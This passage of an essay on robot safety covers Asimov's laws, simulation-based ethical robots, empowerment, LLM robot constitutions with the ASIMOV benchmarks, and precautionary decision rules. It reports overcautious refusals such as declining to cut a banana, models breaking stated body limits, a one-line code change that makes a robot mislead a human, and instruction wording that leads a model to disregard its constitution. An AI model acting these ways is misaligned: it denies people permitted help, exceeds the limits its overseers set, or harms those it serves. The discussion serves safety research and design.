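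The first law sets no minimum probability of harm. Read strictly, it forbids the robot from bringing someone whisky, a kitchen knife or a pair of worn slippers, since each might lead to an injury. This is close to the most extreme version of the precautionary principle.

Asimov knew that his laws could go wrong. In "Runaround", people on Mercury order a robot called Speedy to fetch a vital material from a dangerous pool. The laws in the story have strengths that can balance each other, so Speedy runs in circles around the pool, whereas under a strict ranking it would obey and walk into danger. It keeps circling until a man puts himself in danger, which triggers the first law. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), much of Asimov's book *I, Robot* explores what happens when someone changes the strength or order of the laws.

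### A robot that simulates the consequences

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) implemented the three laws on a real robot. They used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, one of which stood in for a human. About once a second, the other robot's software listed a few places that robot could go, simulated what would happen to both robots in each case and scored the outcomes.

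The researchers simplified the problems that make the laws hard to obey. Overhead cameras tracked reflective markers on the robot and on the machine that played the "human", so the robot did not have to find a person in an image. The robot assumed that the "human" would walk in a straight line to its goal. Harm depended only on the distance from a spot that the researchers had marked as dangerous, and the "human" counted as endangered if it would end up within about 36 centimetres of that spot. In such cases only the "human's" safety affected the score. Otherwise the score depended on the robot's orders and, with less weight, its own safety.

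The robot followed the laws in all four experiments. With no orders, it turned away from the dangerous spot. When the "human" ordered it there, it went. When the "human" walked towards the danger, the robot stepped into its path, even though this took the robot closer to the danger. It did the same when it had orders to go elsewhere, then carried out those orders. The software switched to a new action only if that action scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, which prevented the kind of dithering that traps Speedy.

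Software can apply ranked rules once someone has supplied the facts. But the "human" moved at only about 3 centimetres per second, so it covered about 3 centimetres between checks, while a woman walking at 60 centimetres per second would cover 60. The whisky case is harder still, because the danger isn't at a particular spot on the floor.

A separate layer runs the simulation and scoring to check what the rest of the software proposes. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, also uses a separate layer, so that engineers can inspect and verify the reasoning. They could verify, for example, that the robot always chooses the least bad option when no option is good. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes tests in which researchers marked beforehand which of two or three tasks was preferable under Asimov's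 laws. In the whisky case, somebody would have to decide whether bringing the glass is better or worse than letting the woman fetch it.

Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* includes a modest defence of calling a robot ethical if it estimates consequences. Any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so such a robot takes account of one moral consideration, even if it can't work out which action is right overall.

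### One changed line of code

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a related experiment with two "buttons" marked on the floor. One brought a reward and the other a penalty, and only the robot had information about which was which. A second Nao again stood in for the human and walked towards one of the buttons.

The robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either button. It predicted where both machines would end up in each case, on the assumption that the "human" would go wherever the robot pointed. It then gave each final position a value:

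q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the wrong button. Standing on the wrong button gives a value of about 0.08, and standing a metre away gives more than 0.99. The robot carried out the action with the highest value if that value exceeded the lowest by more than 0.2.

The researchers then changed one line of code, which determined whose value counted.

| Version | Value the robot maximised | "Human" heads for the right button | "Human" heads for the wrong button |
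|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | q of the "human" | Does not interfere | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | Its own q | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus q of the "human" | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

This is unsurprising in one way, since reversing what a program maximises usually reverses its behaviour. But it also means that the abilities that make a robot helpful can make it good at causing harm, whereas padding on the arm can't be reversed like this. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) expects robots that model other people to gain social intelligence. A robot that can predict which suggestions the woman will follow could steer her away from a fourth glass, or towards it if a whisky seller had paid the manufacturer.

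Vanderelst and Winfield consider having the robot check its rules against a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubt this would deter a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing unethical robots will take regulation and legislation.

### Keeping people's options open

Salge and Polani try to do without a definition of harm. They propose that a robot should protect empowerment, which measures how much someone's actions can affect what that person will later perceive:

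E(r) = max I(A; S′ | r)

Here r is the present state of the world, A is a sequence of actions over a chosen period, and S′ is what the person senses at the end of it. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits of information about the actions that the outcome provides. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If each sequence of actions has only one possible outcome, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes.

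Suppose the woman can reach any of eight places in her flat within half a minute. Her empowerment is then log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the robot parks in a doorway and cuts her off from four of those places, her empowerment falls to 2 bits. If the robot pins her against a wall, only one outcome is left and her empowerment is zero. The robot can calculate this without a definition of injury, but it needs a good model of how she moves and what she can perceive.

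Salge and Polani use three versions of a measure called empowerment to approximate Asimov's laws. A robot that protects a person's empowerment keeps out of her way and removes obstacles, which covers part of the first law. A robot that protects its own empowerment avoids getting stuck or broken, as the third law requires. The remaining version, which measures how much the person's actions affect what the robot senses, gives the robot a reason to stay where she can direct it. This is a rough substitute for the obedience required by the second law.

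In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, a result that required no specific rule about lasers. The robot's position matters only when the person is close enough to get past. In The Conversation, one of the researchers adds that such a robot would generally avoid pushing people but could still push someone out of the way of a falling object. It would also have a reason not to lock people up for their own safety, since that would take away most of their options.

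The designer still has to choose how far ahead the robot looks. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) hypothesizes, without a formal analysis, that a robot with a similar aim would weigh the options a dangerous object gives people now against the options they may lose if they hurt themselves with it. Suppose the fourth glass gives the woman one extra bit of choice for an hour, while a broken hip would leave her with 2 bits less for 1,000 waking hours. A robot that counts all 1,000 hours should refuse if the chance of a fall is above one in 2,000. A robot that looks only an hour ahead should bring the glass unless the chance is above one in two. Nobody knows the real chance, so whether the robot overrules her depends largely on the period the designer chooses.

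The designer also has to decide how to combine the three versions. If the person's version always comes first, the robot will ignore the other two, because it can nearly always find some tiny gain for the person. If the three are added together, the robot can put itself ahead of the person. In a computer game that Salge and Polani describe, a companion character saved itself before helping the player, who suffered minor damage. They think this could be a sensible trade, since the companion survived to help later. In a home, though, few people would accept even a minor injury to save a robot.

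### Constitutions in ordinary language

In 2009, roboticists who were asked about building Asimov's laws into robots objected that the laws were in English, which they had no idea how to program. Large language models have removed much of this obstacle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind put a list of written rules before each request to a model, which then applies the rules. They call such a list a robot constitution.

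The rules are meant to improve semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and mean. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

In one example, the model received a constitution, a picture, the role of a robot chef and an instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on. It classified the instruction as a violation, cited a rule about fire and electrical hazards, and proposed turning off the stove first.

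A large model may be able to give the same answer without a constitution, but Sermanet and colleagues see several advantages in writing the rules down. People can read and correct a text, whereas they can't easily read a network's internal numbers. A shared text also gives different models the same standard, which is useful because a model small enough to respond quickly on a robot may have learned less about safety.

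### How software writes and edits the rules

People could write a constitution by hand, as Asimov did, but they would probably overlook many household dangers. Sermanet and colleagues had software invent dangerous situations and write rules to prevent them:

1. The software takes a still image from videos that robots and people with head-mounted cameras recorded during everyday tasks.
2. A model proposes a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change.
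3. The model invents several contexts for the new picture and writes good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up a chainsaw may suit a demolition robot but not a butler clearing the dining table.
4. The model writes rules that would prevent the bad instructions, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

The researchers also used injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. A model rewrote cases from 2023 as situations told by the injured person, such as a man who forgets to use the guard while slicing carrots. Software can derive rules from such reports too, but the researchers used only pictures to generate the constitutions based on everyday scenes. They kept the hospital cases for test questions and training data, and found that rules from the pictures helped with those questions as well.

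This process produces thousands of rules, many of them nearly identical. To merge them, a model checks one rule at a time and rejects it if it has ethical problems. If the rule repeats one already on the list, the model keeps only the more important of the two. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) reports that producing a list of 128 rules took more than 2,000 candidates, of which the model rejected 1,446 as overlapping and 579 for ethical problems. Because the model compares only two rules at a time, it can miss a conflict that appears only when three or more apply together.

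The model then amends the rules by repeatedly looking for a case in which a rule gives a bad result and rewriting the rule to cover that case. Under Asimov's first law, for instance, a robot surgeon might refuse to operate because cutting a patient is an injury, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm. A rule derived from science fiction initially allowed violence in immediate self-defence, but after several rounds of amendment it forbade self-defence that poses any risk to a human.

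Rules can be amended too much, though. A rule against serving whisky to someone who has had three glasses might need exceptions for small glasses, for visitors and for a woman who will otherwise fetch the bottle herself. Sermanet and colleagues found that after ten rounds of amendment the rules tended to be general and wordy, so the model had more to interpret.

This method appeals to a precautionary designer because it can produce rules before anyone is hurt. A model that generates thousands of possible accidents may well include dangers such as a forearm hidden under a tea towel. But in this study, versions of one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposed the dangers, wrote the rules and answered most of the test questions. Any danger the model failed to generate would be missing from both the rules and much of the test. The researchers collected 59 scenes by hand partly to guard against such biases.

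### What a constitution adds

The ASIMOV Benchmark tests a model by giving it a situation and a possible action. If the model is also given a constitution, it must classify the action as violating the constitution or not; otherwise, it must classify the action as undesirable or not. The score is the share of answers that match human judgement, and guessing would give about 50 per cent.

The researchers also ran the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying any constitution. They did this to show how much the constitution itself guides the model when the model's own judgement is unreliable. The table gives some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

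| Rules | Length in characters | Normal | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from pictures, merged | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 rules from pictures, merged and amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, merged and amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
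| 128 rules from pictures, merged and amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues report a top result of 84.3 per cent, averaged over the two conditions. In normal use, the same constitution raised the score from 83.6 to 87.7 per cent, which removed about a quarter of the errors.

Even that gain may come partly from the change of question. The researchers acknowledge that desirability is more ambiguous than a violation, which puts the model without rules at a disadvantage. A constitution containing only the words "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent in normal use, 1.4 percentage points less than the 128 long rules.

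Adding or amending rules in a constitution sometimes lowered the score in normal use. The merged but unamended list of 32 rules scored lower than no rules at all, and ten rounds of amendment reduced the score of Asimov's laws from 85.1 to 81.5 per cent. A designer therefore can't assume that more rules or more careful wording will help, and has to test each version.

She also has to test it again whenever the model changes. On the questions based on hospital reports, Asimov's laws lowered the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent but raised that of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, from 90.6 to 92.0. A list of six generated rules raised both scores, Gemini's to 94.7 per cent. The hospital questions had only 163 human labels, so Gemini's gain of 5 points amounts to about eight answers. Both models are now old, and the gains may differ for current ones.

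Long constitutions did best when good and bad were reversed. A model can apply a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" without judging what is good, whereas applying "Do no harm" depends on the model's idea of harm. But the longest constitution in the table has about 50,000 words, which people would struggle to review and a robot would need time to process. A robot could perhaps consult it before agreeing to fetch a glass, but not before every small movement of its arm.

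The score also treats all mistakes alike. In a live demonstration, the researchers had a model watch a table through a person's camera and check instructions against a constitution. It correctly allowed the person to cut a banana and objected to using the knife on a hand. Another time, it objected to cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items. Refusing to cut a banana and agreeing to cut a hand would each count as one wrong answer, so a designer needs separate figures for needless refusals and missed dangers.

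### Rules from science fiction

*SciFi-Benchmark* asked a model to recall moments in 824 works, mostly films, television series and novels, when a robot or AI made an important decision. The model relied on its memory of the works, so some details are wrong. It described each situation, added better and worse decisions, and wrote rules that would favour the better ones. This produced 9,056 questions and more than 13,000 rules.

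Three people then judged 264 possible answers to 51 of the questions. The main results cover only the 189 answers that all three agreed on, which probably leaves out the hardest cases. The machines' decisions in the original stories matched the human judgements 21.2 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them 79.4 per cent of the time without a constitution and up to 95.8 per cent with one.

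According to the study's summary, generated constitutions raised the score to 95.8 per cent, but the detailed results show that Asimov's three laws reached that score after one round of automatic amendment. A list of 32 rules from science fiction scored 94.2 per cent, a difference of three answers. When good and bad were reversed, the amended laws fell to 45 per cent, while the most resilient generated constitution scored 92.3 per cent.

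Sermanet and colleagues go further than the evidence allows when they infer that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to misunderstand its orders as badly as machines in fiction do. The model may have learned from the same stories and from what people wrote about them. It also only had to judge decisions described in the test, while a robot in a kitchen has to notice that it faces a decision.

### From a correct answer to a safe movement

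A model can answer correctly that a robot should not point a knife at a person and still direct the robot's arm to point one at someone. To follow the rule, the robot has to find the blade, track where people are and control where the tip points throughout the movement. A learned policy may produce the movement commands without applying the rule to each one.

Errors at different stages can add up. Suppose the model judges described situations correctly 95 per cent of the time, the vision software describes the scene correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the arm carries out the decision correctly 98 per cent of the time. If these errors are unrelated and any one of them spoils the result, the robot gets it right in about 84 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98). A written test would have measured only the model's 95 per cent.

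Later tests come closer to a robot's situation. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which uses text, pictures and video. Models have to stay within the limits of a particular body, such as a gripper that is only a simple clamp, and identify the last moment in a video at which someone could have prevented an injury. When a question combined the body's limits, physics and a picture, every model tested broke the stated limits at least 30 per cent of the time. These results date from September 2025, and newer models may do better. Even a perfect score would not show that a robot arm would carry out the answer safely.

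Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that yes-or-no questions and tests of rule-following don't adequately measure whether a model understands a hazard and makes a safe decision. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about a longer course of events. The longer tasks matter for cases like the whisky, where the movement is safe and the danger comes later. The researchers also prepared 40,000 examples to train models to make safer decisions, so that safety depends less on a text the model has to consult each time.

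### Vague rules and different households

One of the generated constitutions in the DeepMind study has 64 rules, and several of them apply to the fourth glass. The robot should always give priority to people's safety and well-being, which favours refusing. It should follow instructions carefully and respect other people's property, which favours bringing the woman her own whisky. It should also avoid assumptions without enough evidence, so it can't just assume she is drunk. The model has to decide how much each rule matters, and two models could reach opposite decisions from the same text.

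Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution can be perfect and that a model needs common sense to apply one. This weakens the case for using constitutions as a precaution, because the rules are least reliable where the model's judgement is poor. In such cases the robot could fall back on a few precise rules. "Never carry a pan of hot oil while a person is in the room" leaves less to interpret than a general duty of care, although the robot still has to detect the person.

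People also disagree about what a robot should do. In the live demonstration, the model flagged cutting an egg as a problem because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers don't treat this as a plain error, since some people consider it wrong to use animals for food. Some households may expect a robot to offer guests a drink, while others may not want it to touch alcohol at all.

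The right rules also depend on the setting. One generated rule forbids the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would make a home robot almost useless but might suit a hospital. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that each organisation adapt its constitution and let members of the group its robots will serve vote on the desired behaviour. A vote can still override a minority, so a home robot should probably let each household change the rules that affect only its own members.

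The woman could then set the whisky limit herself, for example by telling the robot one morning to bring her no more than three glasses in an evening. The rule would be precise and would reflect her own view of the risk instead of the manufacturer's. But late that evening she may tell the robot to delete the rule, and the designer has to decide in advance whether the robot should treat this as a change of mind or as the situation the rule was meant for. One compromise would be to delay the deletion until the next morning.

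### Who can change or bypass the rules

A relative, a thief or a careless technician might also alter the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that the robot compute a hash of the text, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one letter does. The robot would regularly compare this hash with that of the approved version on a trusted server. This would reveal changes to the text but wouldn't help if the approved text were bad or someone had changed the software that applies it. Households that write their own rules would also need a way to get their changes approved.

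*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, describes how the wording of an instruction can sometimes lead a model to disregard its constitution, even if no one has altered the rules. Sermanet and colleagues therefore propose a separate safety module that checks each instruction before it reaches the robot's body. They tested secondary checks of this kind but did not build the complete system. The module would also need trustworthy camera images. If it used the same cameras and vision software as the main model, both could mistake a forearm for cloth.

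A model may also exceed its limits without being tampered with, as the models in the ASIMOV-2.0 tests did. A robot maker that buys a model from another company would have to test whether the model follows its rules when it controls the arm, and repeat the tests after every update.

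## Justifying precaution when the probabilities are unknown

Every safeguard on the kitchen robot takes time or money, or makes the robot less useful. The maker can estimate these drawbacks fairly well, but not how many injuries the safeguards will prevent. A manager could reasonably ask why the company should pay for safeguards before anyone has shown that the robot is dangerous.

The case for paying has three premises and a conclusion:

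1. Robots that work among people in places like homes may injure someone seriously.
2. Nobody can estimate the probability of this well.
3. Design measures would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.
4. Makers therefore owe people these measures before there is proof of harm.

### How strong the premises are

The first premise is easy to accept for a strong robot arm, since it can break bones at ordinary working speeds and vision software is known to miss people. The premise is harder to accept for a child's attachment to a robot, because people disagree about whether attachment is harmful.

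The second premise is partly true. The legal scholar Farber explains that cost-benefit analysis works when people can quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence, and becomes much harder when they can't, for instance because an event has never happened before. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues that such uncertainty is real, which many economists deny, and suggests that it may affect problems raised by AI. But robot designers usually have some information. For example, a hundred visits without an injury make an injury rate of one in ten very unlikely, though a wide range of lower rates may remain plausible.

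Designers could also just pick a probability. If they know nothing about a hidden fault, they might give "fault" and "no fault" equal chances, which makes a fault 50 per cent likely. But if they list a camera fault, an arm fault, a speech fault and no fault, the same method makes a fault 75 per cent likely. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating the world like a casino with known odds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he warns that this creates an illusion of control.

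The third premise is the most likely to fail, because the strength of the evidence varies widely between measures. It is strong for padding, fairly good for safety filters and weakest for robot constitutions. People also have to agree on which drawbacks are acceptable, and these may include worse health for those who go without a robot's help.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also needs a moral premise, because a measure can be cheap and useful without anyone having a duty to take it. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, base this premise on consent. They cite an argument that a person may perhaps play Russian roulette with her own life, but not with someone else's, even if the chance of death is one in many millions. The older woman has agreed to live with the kitchen robot, but her grandchildren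 and visiting nurse have not consented to the risk.

Taken literally, a ban on imposing risks on people without their consent would also forbid driving past pedestrians. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar therefore treat precaution as a political principle for societies that want to avoid such risks while also pursuing other goals. This seems a workable basis for the conclusion. It obliges the maker to reduce the danger to visitors but does not require a robot that could never hurt them.

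### A robot with a possible hidden fault

To compare ways of deciding, suppose the older people in a group of households suffer 50 injuries a year that a robot could prevent, mostly from falls. A full-speed robot prevents all 50, but if its software has a hidden fault, it causes 100 others. A limited robot, with a slower and weaker arm, prevents 40 and, if the fault exists, causes 10. Without the fault, neither robot injures anyone. All the injuries are equally serious, and the fault has probability p.

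The table gives injuries prevented minus injuries caused.

| Choice | No fault | Fault | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed robot | 50 | −50 | 50 − 100p |
| Limited robot | 40 | 30 | 40 − 10p |
| No robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expected value is the average result, weighted by probability. The limited robot has a higher expected value than the full-speed one when

40 − 10p > 50 − 100p, so p > 1/9

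and it always beats having no robot. The company therefore doesn't need to know p. It only has to judge whether p is above or below about 11 per cent, and a mistake in the cautious direction costs little. If p is really 5 per cent, choosing the limited robot means 5.5 more injuries a year on average. If p is 40 per cent, it means 26 fewer.

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case, and it requires no probabilities. The limited robot's worst case is 30, compared with −50 and 0 for the other two options, so maximin also selects the limited robot.

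Minimax regret compares each option with what would, in hindsight, have been the company's best choice. The full-speed robot could turn out 80 injuries worse than the best choice, having no robot 50 worse, and the limited robot only 10 worse, so this rule also favors the limited robot.

Proportionate precaution means choosing a level of protection and then using the mildest measure that achieves it. If the company requires that its robot never cause more injuries than it prevents, the limited robot meets that standard and only the full-speed robot fails it, so a ban is unnecessary. The European Parliament's code for robotics engineers does not set the level of protection, so somebody still has to choose it.

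The example treats causing an injury as no worse than failing to prevent one, but many people would disagree. If each injury the robot causes counts double, the expected values become 50 − 200p and 40 − 20p, and the limited robot is better when p exceeds 1/18, or about 6 per cent.

### When caution loses

Whether these rules agree depends on the numbers, which the next table changes in three ways. Each pair of figures gives the result without the fault, then with it. Having no robot still scores zero.

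| Change | Full-speed robot | Limited robot | Highest expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault makes the full-speed robot cause only 15 injuries | 50, 35 | 40, 30 | Full speed | Full speed | Full speed |
| The fault makes the full-speed robot cause 60 injuries; the limited robot prevents 5 and may cause 4 | 50, −10 | 5, 1 | Full speed unless p is above 80% | Limited | Full speed |
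| The limited robot may cause 45 injuries | 50, −50 | 40, −5 | Limited if p is between 18% and 89% | No robot | Limited |

In the first row, the speed limit does more harm than good whether or not the fault exists. Perhaps the arm was already light enough that slowing it prevented few blows and left more people to carry their own plates. The limit would be a mistake even if the company knew nothing about p.

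In the second row, the limited robot is so slow that hardly anyone uses it. Maximin still selects it to avoid a worst case that is only 11 injuries worse, even though this means preventing 45 fewer injuries if there is no fault. In the third row, maximin keeps both robots out of people's homes because the limited one could cause a net 5 injuries, although it would prevent 40 if there were no fault.

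Philosophers and economists disagree about which decision rule expresses precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson favours maximin because precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, while Chisholm and Clarke favour minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. For care robots, minimax regret seems better because the lost benefits are themselves injuries. But minimax regret requires subtracting the value of one outcome from that of another, which is hard when one is a loss of privacy and the other is a broken hip. Maximin only requires ranking the outcomes.

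In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) argues that maximin is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. He accepts it under a few conditions, including some cases where regulators can't assign probabilities. His earlier book *Laws of Fear* also defends maximin under uncertainty, particularly for extremely bad outcomes. On this view, the kitchen robot by itself gives little reason to use maximin, because a broken forearm is serious but hardly extreme. A fault that made thousands of robots attack people at once would be a much stronger reason to use it.

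### Harm on both sides

The best-known objection to precaution goes further than Tamburrini's warning in the EURON roadmap about paralysis. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) considers a strong version of the principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argues that this version gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, creates some such risk.

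The kitchen robot illustrates the objection. The robot might break people's arms, so the strong version forbids selling it. Without the robot, the woman has to carry her own plates and may fall, so the strong version also forbids keeping it off the market. A slower robot could still hit her and would help her less, so the strong version rules out that compromise too.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry most about dangers that come to mind easily. A woman the robot saves from falling may never know it, so her case won't appear in any record of benefits.

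De Luca-Baratta argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Social Robots, and the Mitigation of Risk*, a proposal for AI ethics, that when nobody can predict the results of a decision but some could be gravely harmful, people should minimise the risk of the harmful ones. One of the examples is whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save several pedestrians. A car that protects its passenger may kill the pedestrians, but if cars are designed to sacrifice passengers, people may refuse to buy them and more may die in ordinary traffic. Since either design could lead to many deaths, this principle also doesn't settle the choice without some estimate of how buyers will behave.

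Sunstein's objection does not apply to weak versions of the principle, which he considers sensible. He suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence regulation. For the robot, one failed laboratory trial could lead to more trials, and repeated failures could lead to a warning for buyers. This approach is a good start, but the drawbacks of the response matter too. If slowing the arm has almost no drawbacks, one failed trial may be enough to justify it.

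### Replies from Gardiner and Steel

One reply is that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most formulations apply only to serious threats, and Alan Randall argues that the dangers of acting and not acting are usually unequal. In support, the philosopher Daniel Steel finds many historical cases where long delays led to serious harm, while several supposed examples of excessive caution involved little or no regulation, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

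The historical evidence comes from environmental and health policy, so it may not apply equally to robots. Steel explains the delays partly by noting that influential companies gain immediately while the harm is uncertain or distant. That could easily happen if people slowly lose strength because they no longer carry anything. It seems less likely with a broken forearm, which the injured person notices immediately and can blame on the robot.

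Another reply is to ignore threats with too little evidence behind them. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel explains that this does not solve the problem, because there may also be enough evidence that a precaution causes harm, and the principle would then recommend both taking the precaution and not taking it. With care robots, the evidence that frail people fall without help may well be stronger than the evidence of a hidden fault.

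Some philosophers reply that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. Steel objects that a regulator who restricts a product is also acting, so any harm from the restriction falls under the stronger duty. His objection has less force when a company limits its own robot. If the company's robot broke someone's arm, the company would have caused that harm, whereas if it sold a slower robot, it would only be helping people less.

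Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only when people can't reliably know the probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. The original invented example doesn't fully meet these conditions. Without the fault, the full-speed robot prevents ten more broken wrists than the limited one, and the company ought to care about those injuries. The conditions would fit better if the fault could kill people and limiting the robot's speed only made clearing the table take five minutes longer.

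Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When they are met, decision rules that often conflict will recommend the same choice, as they did in the original example, so the conditions offer little help with harder trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also doubts that Gardiner's rule captures our intuitions about caution, and suggests that a collection of practices from navigation captures them better.

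Steel's own answer depends on proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that meets the consistency requirement. To apply proportionality, people first set a safety target and then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

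We can test this on the original example by counting every injury, whether the robot causes it or fails to prevent it. In the worst case, there are 100 injuries with the full-speed robot, 20 with the limited robot and 50 if robots are banned. If the target is at most 30 injuries and a plausible fault is enough evidence, the principle rules out both the full-speed robot and a ban but allows the limited robot, so the objection that precaution forbids everything fails here.

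But suppose the target is at most 15 injuries. No option meets it in the worst case, so the paralysis returns. The company could restore consistency by demanding stronger evidence of the fault, such as an observed failure in testing. Until it observed one, the company would assume there was no fault, and the full-speed robot would pass. An overly strict target can therefore lead to less precaution. Steel also holds that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats, which counts against demanding stronger evidence here. The company would do better to accept a target it can meet.

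### How much proof to ask for

A company can assume a hidden fault that doesn't exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). Scientists usually take more care to avoid false positives, because these add false claims to the body of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals for regulators to take more care to avoid false negatives instead, since treating a dangerous product as safe can be disastrous.

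The original example shows how far to reverse it. A false positive means using the limited robot when full speed would have been safe, at a cost of 10 injuries a year. A false negative costs 80, the difference between −50 and 30. The company should therefore act as if the fault exists when its probability exceeds

10 / (10 + 80) = 1/9

which is the same threshold as before. The maker would have to show that the robot is at least eight-ninths likely to be free of the fault. If a missed fault cost only 10 injuries, the threshold would be one half. This makes the burden of proof depend on the damage that each mistake would do, and not simply on who proposes the product.

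This approach works only if engineers report what they believe. If the testers, the designers and the regulator each double the estimate in turn to be safe, a 2 per cent chance becomes 16 per cent and crosses the threshold, although nobody has learned anything new. Decision-makers should apply caution after the engineers have given their best estimate.

Demanding proof also affects who can compete. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar mention companies that have invoked precaution against rivals who can't afford expensive safety studies. A small firm with a light, slow robot arm could lose to a large one with a heavy arm and a big testing budget. Regulators could reduce this problem by accepting cheap physical measurements where those are enough.

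### The cost of waiting and the use of review

The benefits lost by delaying a technology are easy to overlook because people are unlikely to miss what they have never had. In the original example, each year without any robot brings 30 to 40 more injuries than a year with the limited one. Supporters of a "proactionary" principle, as Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar describe it, argue that people should promote new technology and learn to deal with its effects. They have a point about lost benefits, but the people who learn from an accident are often not the ones who get hurt.

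The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* describes a hypothetical regulator with modern scientific knowledge who must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might reject it because of global warming, which would also prevent industrialisation and the improvement in living standards that followed. Approving it without conditions would ignore the climate damage. The OECD recommends considering options between a ban and unconditional approval, such as small pilots or authorisation with periodic reviews of the technology's effects.

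The hypothetical company could start with the limited robot and review it after a year. If the fault exists, that robot causes an average of 10 injuries a year. If these occur at random, the probability of a year with none is about e^(−10), or one in 22,000, so a year without injuries would be strong evidence against the fault. The company could then raise the speed, though the faster robot would have prevented 10 more injuries during that year. If nobody carried out the review for ten years, that number would rise to 100.

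The first year would be less informative if people didn't report injuries or if the fault appeared only at full speed. The company should therefore raise the speed in stages and check the results at each stage. It should also decide in advance which results would lead it to reduce the speed again, because a company with thousands of robots to sell may be slow to recognise bad results.

Economists give a separate reason to start cautiously. When a decision could have irreversible results and better information may arrive later, a reversible option has extra value, known as quasi-option value. For example, a company that starts with a low speed limit can raise it next year, but a fatal blow to the head is permanent. This reasoning favours a software limit over a weak motor, because updating software is easier than replacing a motor. However, the weak motor protects people more reliably when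 the software fails. A compromise would be a mechanical limiter that a technician can remove after a review.

Software updates make review harder. The European Environment Agency, in a passage the OECD quotes, observes that by the time there is clear evidence of harm, companies may have changed the technology and can again claim that it is safe. A robot maker could respond to each accident report by saying that the accident involved an earlier version of the software. To prevent this, a regulator could apply the old version's accident record to the new one unless the maker shows that the update removed the cause.

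The reason for caution also matters. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity-aversion, which means deciding pessimistically because there are no sharp probabilities, from risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes. If the robot's speed limit is based on ambiguity-aversion, it should loosen as good data arrive. Under risk-avoidance, some extra caution may remain even when the probability is known. The paper argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation, so a company should not promise that good data will remove every limit.

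### A surgeon who can take over

In *The Bot is Up!*, Jones and Bramstedt (2026) apply precaution to robots in operating theatres through a framework called HOT-Bot, for humane, oversight and transparency. They want surgeons to keep control of AI-assisted operations "for now", with the power to correct or stop the robot at any time. They also want surgeons to tell patients beforehand that the robot uses AI and to explain its limits.

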